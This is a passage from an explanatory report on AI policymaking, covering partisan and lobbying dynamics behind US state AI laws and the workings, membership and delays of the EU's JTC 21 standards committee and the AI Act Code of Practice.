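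Colorado passed two laws a year apart with very different votes. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed it or asked for large exemptions. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year's bill restricted facial recognition in schools as well as by the police, so the vote was not only about police powers. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI. It won some Republican votes even though it was the stricter law.

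Republican legislators may have listened to the academics, or they may have heard from fewer business owners. Four cases are too few to distinguish these explanations. The survey is also limited, with a response rate of about 2% and no respondents from California or Texas. All four measures passed, so the study cannot show how often choosing the wrong subject causes a bill to fail.

Still, the idea fits what happened in 2026. Child safety and the price of electricity worry voters of both parties, while the argument over discrimination is tied to race and to the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes. But moving a bill away from a divisive subject can weaken it. Supporters of Idaho's bill got it passed by dropping the requirement that would have mattered most to someone the software treated unfairly.

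Jacobson and colleagues found that the parties could agree on mild measures, such as telling job applicants that software will review their video interviews, but tended to divide over stronger ones. This finding has held up less well than others in the study. Republican states have since passed chatbot laws with real duties, and Republican chatbot bills are more likely than Democratic ones to include strict age checks. So on some subjects, Republicans care less about how strong a rule is than about whom it protects.

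Only 31% of the AI laws passed in early 2026 had sponsors from both parties, about the same share as the year before. Republicans and Democrats mostly passed similar laws in different states.

### Rich states and poor states

A state's wealth also seems to affect how much it does about AI. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states proposed the most AI legislation, while older, poorer and conservative states proposed much less. A follow-up, Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills*, suggests that the less active states either oppose regulation or lack the capacity to produce it.

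The distinction matters to a safety group because a legislature that lacks staff might welcome outside help, while one that opposes regulation would not. The pattern alone is not enough to tell which explanation is true, because a state can be both poor and conservative.

Party made only a modest difference to whether a state passed any AI law in early 2026. By July, about 61% of states under full Republican control had passed one, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. The difference is much clearer for frontier safety, where all three states with full laws are Democratic. A frontier law also requires more specialist knowledge than a chatbot warning, which a state with few staff could copy from a neighbour.

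### Election money and lobbying

AI companies and investors have put large sums into elections through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit but cannot donate to candidates' campaigns. The super PAC network Leading the Future has more than $100 million in backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It threatened to support candidates who opposed state AI regulation, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, a summary of a September 2026 news report.

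Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, became one of the main targets of a super PAC network when he ran for the US House. Politico reports that the network spent well over $1 million against him. Other super PACs, backed by Meta and Google, had put $10.7 million into ten races for the California legislature by May 2026.

A super PAC's money is as useful in one state as in another, unlike a lobbyist's contacts. A super PAC may also influence legislators without spending anything on their races, because a legislator whose campaign costs $100,000 has reason to hesitate to sponsor a bill that could attract $1 million in hostile advertising.

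PYMNTS reports that advocacy groups that want stricter rules have raised enough money to keep people in state capitals throughout a session. Some of their funding is connected to Anthropic, which supports safety requirements for the largest developers. This resembles a case Olson described, in which one large member with a strong interest in the outcome pays for something that many others want. Industry critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. Anthropic replies that its proposals cover only companies earning more than $500 million a year and would not burden start-ups.

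Even if Anthropic's motives are good, its money is likely to help some safety interests more than others. The company wants rules on frontier models, as do catastrophic-risk groups. A union worried about workplace surveillance, or a civil-rights group working on tenant screening, has no obvious similar donor among the large developers.

Trade associations continue to lobby against much of what the states propose. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) describes the Computer & Communications Industry Association's objections to broad definitions, complicated compliance rules and developer liability for what users do. The association wants one national approach to AI, as it does for privacy. But technology lobbyists are increasingly asking states to pass laws that match one another, instead of trying to prevent state laws altogether.

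### Whether money decided the outcomes

Leading the Future has backed at least one losing candidate, the incumbent Utah state senator whom Doug Fiefia defeated in 2026. Fiefia now plans to bring back his AI safety bill.

In late 2025, well-funded opponents and the threat of federal action seemed capable of stopping state legislation. By September 2026, many legislators thought fighting the industry would help them win elections. Jeremy Kudon, who runs an industry group backed by Andreessen's firm, agreed that legislators had become more interested in AI regulation as polls turned against the technology. Kudon had little reason to exaggerate this, so the account is more believable than the same claim from an advocate.

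In 2026 Quinnipiac surveys, nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development (cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). Gause and Lorenz's study of federal lobbying suggested that legislators become harder to persuade in private once the public is paying attention, and something similar may have happened with AI in state legislatures.

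Fiefia's victory is weak evidence that money did not matter. A super PAC can support a candidate without spending much, so one can infer little from the result about what a million-dollar campaign would have done. A candidate's defeat would not prove that the money was responsible either, because donors often choose races they expect to win. The earlier threats may also have deterred people from introducing bills, which election results would not show.

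Public opinion has helped some safety groups much more than others. Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester's bills on high-risk AI systems and companion chatbots stalled amid industry opposition, but she now expects a bill on children's chatbots to do better. Rhode Island passed chatbot safeguards in June. Opposition to data centres has put pressure on governors who had been friendly to the industry, including Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania and Greg Abbott in Texas.

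Less visible protections have moved more slowly despite the polls. Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 that lets a state commission study whether independent verification would be useful. Voters can make a legislator want to pass an AI law, but few will follow an argument over what an auditor may see. Lobbyists and advocates in the capital therefore still have a lot of influence over the details.

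### Evidence in comments to federal agencies

Popularity matters less when a federal agency asks for written comments, because the agency mainly wants information and legal arguments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined who supplied evidence on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments, and checked the method against comments they had labelled by hand.

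Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. The estimates below adjust for comment length and for differences between proposals and between organisations. The last column multiplies each ratio by four, the number of citations expected in a typical business comment.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
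| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

Civil society organisations cited nearly twice as many sources as businesses did for the same length of text. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws and court cases more than three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to the associations they fund.

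These results complicate one explanation for business influence over agency rules. Yackee and Yackee found that agencies in the 1990s tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, perhaps because those comments contained better information. If better information does explain that influence, the advantage in AI policy does not come from citing more research. Companies can still describe how their own systems work, which outside groups may not be able to learn from published sources. Tran and colleagues also point out that the industry can reach officials in other ways, including lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

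In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses, so heavy self-citation was not limited to industry. But 64% of the papers businesses cited from their own research had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 49% for civil society organisations.

The study leaves out most of what ordinary people wrote. Tran and colleagues excluded attachments shorter than two pages because earlier research had found little substance in them, and mass campaigns because it had found they had little influence. Individuals had sent about 80% of the 10,452 short comments excluded. A parent's one-page account of what a chatbot told their child would not appear in the data, although it might have been the most effective testimony at a state hearing.

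Commenters who cite more evidence do not necessarily get the rules they want. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether agencies followed the comments, but they cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

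## AI: the European committee that writes technical standards

The European Union has a single AI law for all its member countries, so safety groups did not have to win the same argument in dozens of legislatures. But the AI Act, in force since August 2024, leaves many of its details to a private committee called JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 countries, set it up in June 2021. JTC 21 meets in private, and the standards it writes can determine what a company must do to obey the law.

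Most of the Act concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, education, courts or critical infrastructure. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, estimates that these make up 10 to 15% of all AI. Under Article 9, a company that sells a high-risk system must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and ensure that the remaining risk is "acceptable".

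The Act sets no figure for acceptable risk. Suppose a program that ranks job applicants recommends 30% of the men and 24% of the women. A standard could set a maximum gap, or it could require only that the company measure the gap, decide whether to accept it and record its reasons. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on the process more than the result, and that "it tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". JTC 21 is the first committee to write EU standards of this kind for fundamental rights, as earlier ones dealt with matters such as whether a toy could catch fire.

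### From the Commission's request to the legal effect

The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and amended the request in 2025. It left out ETSI, the third official European standards body, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. If so, the Commission also chose its venue partly based on who was already there.

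A European standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard. If the Commission approves it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can try to prove compliance another way, but most will prefer the certainty of the standard. Companies also assess most high-risk systems themselves, so the firm with the hiring program could check its product against the standard and start selling it without an outside inspection.

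The table shows who can take part in each stage. It draws on the European Commission's February 2026 account of the process and on CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for the people who run their committees. The "four funded bodies" are organisations that the EU pays to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms.

| Stage | Who can speak | Who decides |
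|---|---|---|
| Request for a standard | The four funded bodies, which the Commission consults | The Commission |
| Drafting in a working group | Individual experts, including those from the four bodies; Commission officials as observers | The experts, by consensus |
| Committee meetings | National delegations; the four bodies and the Commission as observers | National delegations |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body; the four bodies directly | National standards bodies, by vote |
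| Formal vote | National standards bodies; the four bodies can comment | National standards bodies, by vote |
| Review and citation | Commission officials | The Commission |
| Objection after citation | The European Parliament and member countries | The Commission |

JTC 21's Working Group 2, led by a representative of small businesses, is responsible for the risk-management standard. Its experts speak for themselves or their employers, not their countries. Their progress through the text is slow. By November 2025, the group had dealt with requests to reconsider the definitions and the requirements for a company's overall system, but was still going through requests about the risk-management process itself, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for the committee.

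Seven Commission officials have registered as observers. They explain the law to the experts and warn them when a draft would probably fail the final review, but they do not write the text or vote on it.

Only the national standards bodies vote, as at ISO. The four funded bodies may submit a formal opinion on a draft, and the national bodies can see that opinion while the ballot is open. In its part of the CEN and CENELEC slides, ETUC says this right has "limited teeth" and that ETUC seldom uses it.

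The European Commission reviews the finished standard against a checklist. For example, the text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and another tester should get the same result from any test. In February 2025 about a dozen officials used the checklist on all the drafts and found several problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets its legal aims. It can refuse to cite a poor standard, and could then write its own "common specifications" to replace it. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

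### How many members come from industry

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles clearly described as members. It found 143 people. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the groups it reported.

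| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, usually one from each. Microsoft and IBM were each represented by four current employees.

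The European Commission has given two different answers about whether industry holds a majority on the committee. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025. In the same reply, the Commission said it held no official statistics on this.

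Outsiders can repeat the LinkedIn count. Its main weakness is that it missed many people, since the Commission says that more than 200 experts had registered. If there were 200, including all 143 in the count, the share working for corporations and consultancies was between 39% (if none of the missing 57 did) and 68% (if all of them did). Consultants may also be more likely than civil servants to mention the committee online, because advertising a seat on it can win them clients, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions it.

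A questionnaire can reach members who never mention the committee in public, but it describes only those who answered, and members had just over two weeks to respond. ETUC (2025) reports that the survey asked about nationality, gender and the interests each person represented, and that the organisers planned to compare the answers with attendance records. That comparison would be useful because people who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to respond. The Commission did not give the response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

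Consultants may account for much of the disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with industry because companies often pay them, but a self-employed consultant answering the questionnaire might choose "independent". Moving the 24 consultants out of the industry group would raise the non-industry share of the 143 people from 45% to 62%. The two sources could therefore differ on whether industry has a majority even if they had counted the same people. Consultants do not have to name their clients, so neither method can show whose interests they represent.

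Headcount is also a poor guide to influence. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company that pays two of those five has more influence than its share of the membership suggests.

### Companies in several national delegations

A company with offices in ten countries can apply to join ten national committees. Membership fees are a minor expense for a multinational, and it can pay consultants to take part in countries where it has no office. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points. This looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". That expert was anonymous, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled people from one company representing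 different countries and supporting each other's comments.

The few national committees that publish their membership have a similar balance. Industry makes up more than half of the French committee, and civil society makes up 4%. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM each have several people on it. Two of the 89 members of the British committee come from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry.

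Microsoft employees have regularly led at least three national delegations. Ireland's standards body and Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 meeting in the company's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national host chooses the venue, and that the next meeting after Dublin was at a university in Bath. The leader of a delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but somebody who knows the draft well and has time to prepare can do a lot to shape that position beforehand.

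Ireland or the Netherlands might still vote against a company's wishes. The campaign against the candle test for electronics reached enough national committees to defeat a draft, but it needed only "no" votes. A consumer group that wants the risk-management standard to include a maximum gap between men and women needs people to argue for it while the working group is drafting, and then enough national committees to keep it in the text. ETUC says it does not have the 34 experts it would need to put one in every country.

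### What the funded groups can afford

The European Commission gives these average annual grants, which cover all the standards work of each organisation and not only AI:

| Organisation | Interest | Average annual grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
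| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The Commission's evaluation of the system found that EU money offsets most of these organisations' costs. Without that money, most of their seats would probably be empty. The funding partly solves Olson's problem, because European consumers can be represented without having to organise and pay dues.

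ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards, supported by 14 to 17 experts. The same people also work on standards for products such as face masks, wind turbines and hairdressers' gloves. Before it joins a committee, ETUC asks whether the standard directly affects workers, whether it has an expert who can contribute, and whether it can afford to take part for several years. It calls the system "pay to play".

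Unions have another reason for caution. ETUC sees a limit to standardisation on subjects that employers and unions normally negotiate, such as staff performance management. If it helped write a standard on that subject, it might give employers a reason to follow the standard instead of bargaining.

The EU's four categories include neither civil-rights groups nor groups worried about catastrophic risk. Some groups outside these categories have joined anyway, including Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. But one expert from a nonprofit waited nine months for access to the documents. The European Commission says societal groups are much better represented in JTC 21 than in work on other product-safety laws, and the civil society experts who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory thought they were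 improving the drafts. Because the working groups decide by consensus, a well-prepared expert with no vote can still change the wording.

### Why international standards matter

CEN and CENELEC often adopt a standard that ISO or the IEC has already written. At the end of 2023, direct adoptions made up 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Agreements between the organisations give priority to international work if it meets European needs. Adopting an existing standard saves effort, and a company that sells in many countries would prefer one standard to several.

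The four funded bodies have an automatic right to join European committees but not international ones. If ISO makes the important decisions first, a group like ANEC has to find another way to join and pay for a second set of meetings. Several people who knew both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies were far more dominant at the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, which a Huawei vice president chaired, than at the European one. The joint committee is also developing a standard on what AI incident reports should contain, and parents and patients who want to influence it may have even less chance there than in Brussels.

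The main test of this arrangement concerned ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations should manage AI. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. Large American companies wanted JTC 21 to use 42001 for this requirement. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

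The international standard defines risk from the organisation's point of view. Suppose the company with the hiring program thinks there is a 1% chance that the program's bias against women will lead to a €1 million legal claim, and that fixing it would cost €50,000. The expected loss is €10,000, so a company managing only its own risk might leave the program alone. The AI Act addresses the harm to the women the program rejects, whether or not they sue. Another difficulty was that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products.

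Experts in JTC 21 objected, and the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission judged the international standard unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21 then went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. Its working group agreed unanimously on a new draft in October 2025.

Public review limited the industry's influence here. A company gains little from a European standard that does not bring a presumption of conformity, so the Commission's opinion mattered even though the Commission had no vote. That opinion also gave the experts who objected an argument that did not depend on how many people agreed with them. In the cigarette case, by contrast, EU law already named the ISO test, so officials who wanted a different one could not simply withhold approval.

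The outcome still partly favoured industry. A Microsoft employee remained the editor, and the new standard started from the international one. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay, though the organisation offers no direct evidence. The Commission could also easily notice the problem, because the definition of risk plainly conflicted with the Act. The Commission would find it harder to reject a standard that used the right definition but allowed weak tests.

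### Who can see the committee's work

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which began as a dispute between an Irish builder and its supplier of crushed stone, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law even though private bodies write them. One reason was that the Commission has to monitor their development in detail and check the final text.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court found an "overriding public interest" in releasing copyrighted standards that two nonprofits had requested from the Commission (Euronews, 2024). People should therefore be able to read a finished AI standard for free once the Commission has cited it.

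Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same principles should apply while experts are still writing a standard. In January 2025, the Commission had told the group that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". The group complained to the Ombudsman that July. It wanted CEN and CENELEC to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

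The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also opposed holding the committee to the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude companies that make AI systems, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

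That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it does not explain why their names should be kept from the public. A Microsoft engineer could disclose their employer and still attend. Disclosure would also settle most of the argument over the membership figures, with little downside. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

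Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) explains that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that its review of their work was meaningful, and that it was trying to involve civil society more. Anjinho also suggested ways to increase transparency. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome under a headline about those suggestions. Because the Ombudsman cannot order an institution to act, the complainant won support for its argument but no right to see a list of members.

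### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. When it became clear that most would be late, the boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC's technical work changed the procedure. In September 2025 they postponed new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. In October they asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if the national bodies had approved it at the public enquiry.

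CEN and CENELEC describe these measures as exceptional and temporary, and say they consulted the four funded bodies. Each draft still goes back to its working group for final comments and then to public enquiry. But if the enquiry result is positive, JTC 21 will address any comments in the next version, after the current one is in use. A consumer group that spots a weak requirement during the enquiry would therefore have little chance of getting it changed before publication. It could persuade some national bodies to vote against the whole draft, or wait for the revision.

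The small drafting groups also favour people who already have time for the work. An expert who can attend one meeting a month is less likely to join a group writing to a deadline than an expert whose employer pays for full-time participation. ETUC reports that some JTC 21 experts raised concerns about the October decisions, and that the chair then drew up a plan to take account of them.

The quality-management standard was the first of the main standards to reach public enquiry, which ran until 22 January 2026. Around that time, the Commission was still pressing for what CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue standards", and the committee expected the risk-management draft to follow soon. By July, the quality-management standard was out as EN 18286, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet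 from Luxembourg. The standards on risk management, bias, data quality, cybersecurity and human oversight were still in development. The new target for the main standards was the end of 2026.

A published standard gives a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only after the Commission cites it. In February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Act. A company could still use EN 18286 as guidance before its citation.

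Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI were originally to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards were not ready. The duties would then start by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and by August 2028 for regulated products. Job applicants screened by AI could therefore wait up to sixteen months longer for the Act's protection.

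A private committee's slow progress became a reason to delay a public law. Legislators had written the Act to take effect on time whether or not the standards existed, but regulators would then have had to enforce it against companies with no agreed way to comply, which would have been hardest for small firms. The delay also benefits anyone who prefers no rule to a strict one, as it did when advertisers failed to agree on Do Not Track. It has innocent explanations too, since nobody had written standards on fundamental rights before and the committee had to reach consensus among far more people than usual.

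### The Code of Practice

The EU chose a different venue for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act provides for a Code of Practice that explains how developers of these models can meet the Act's requirements. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to draft the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist well known for warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

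Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Participants could comment on successive drafts. Model developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory thought this made the process at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21, and expected developers to do most of the work.

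That was its view in January 2025, while the chairs were still drafting the code. The final code appeared in July 2025, with a long chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to assess whether a model could escape human control, manipulate people on a large scale, carry out serious cyberattacks or help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. These are the main concerns of catastrophic-risk groups, and a code written by developers alone would probably have required less.

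Catastrophic-risk experts could gain influence more easily here than in JTC 21. Some became chairs or vice-chairs and wrote the text. Others could send detailed comments to people who already understood the subject, without joining a national standards body or finding allies in 34 countries. A group with ten technical staff and no members could comment effectively in this way. The arrangement suited the experts partly because the AI Office had chosen chairs with relevant expertise. Different appointments could have favoured consumer or labour groups instead.

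| | JTC 21 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Experts in working groups, many of them from companies | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who approves it | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The chairs, then the Commission and member countries |
| Special access | Companies can join several national committees | Developers had separate workshops with the chairs |
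| How a safety group takes part | Through a national body or as one of the four funded bodies | By registering and commenting on drafts |
| Public access to drafts | Limited, mainly at the public enquiry | Published during the process |

The developers had bargaining power because signing the code is voluntary. If the chairs had asked for too much, few companies would have signed, and the Commission would have had to judge each developer's compliance separately. Meta refused to sign even the final version, though a developer that refuses still has to obey the Act.

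Under the Act, developers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. If the Commission requests one, it will be written by a standards committee in which national bodies vote and catastrophic-risk groups have no reserved place. Those groups would at least have the code to defend. A nonprofit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would "set the tone" because it came first, and the experience with ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an existing text is hard to set aside completely.
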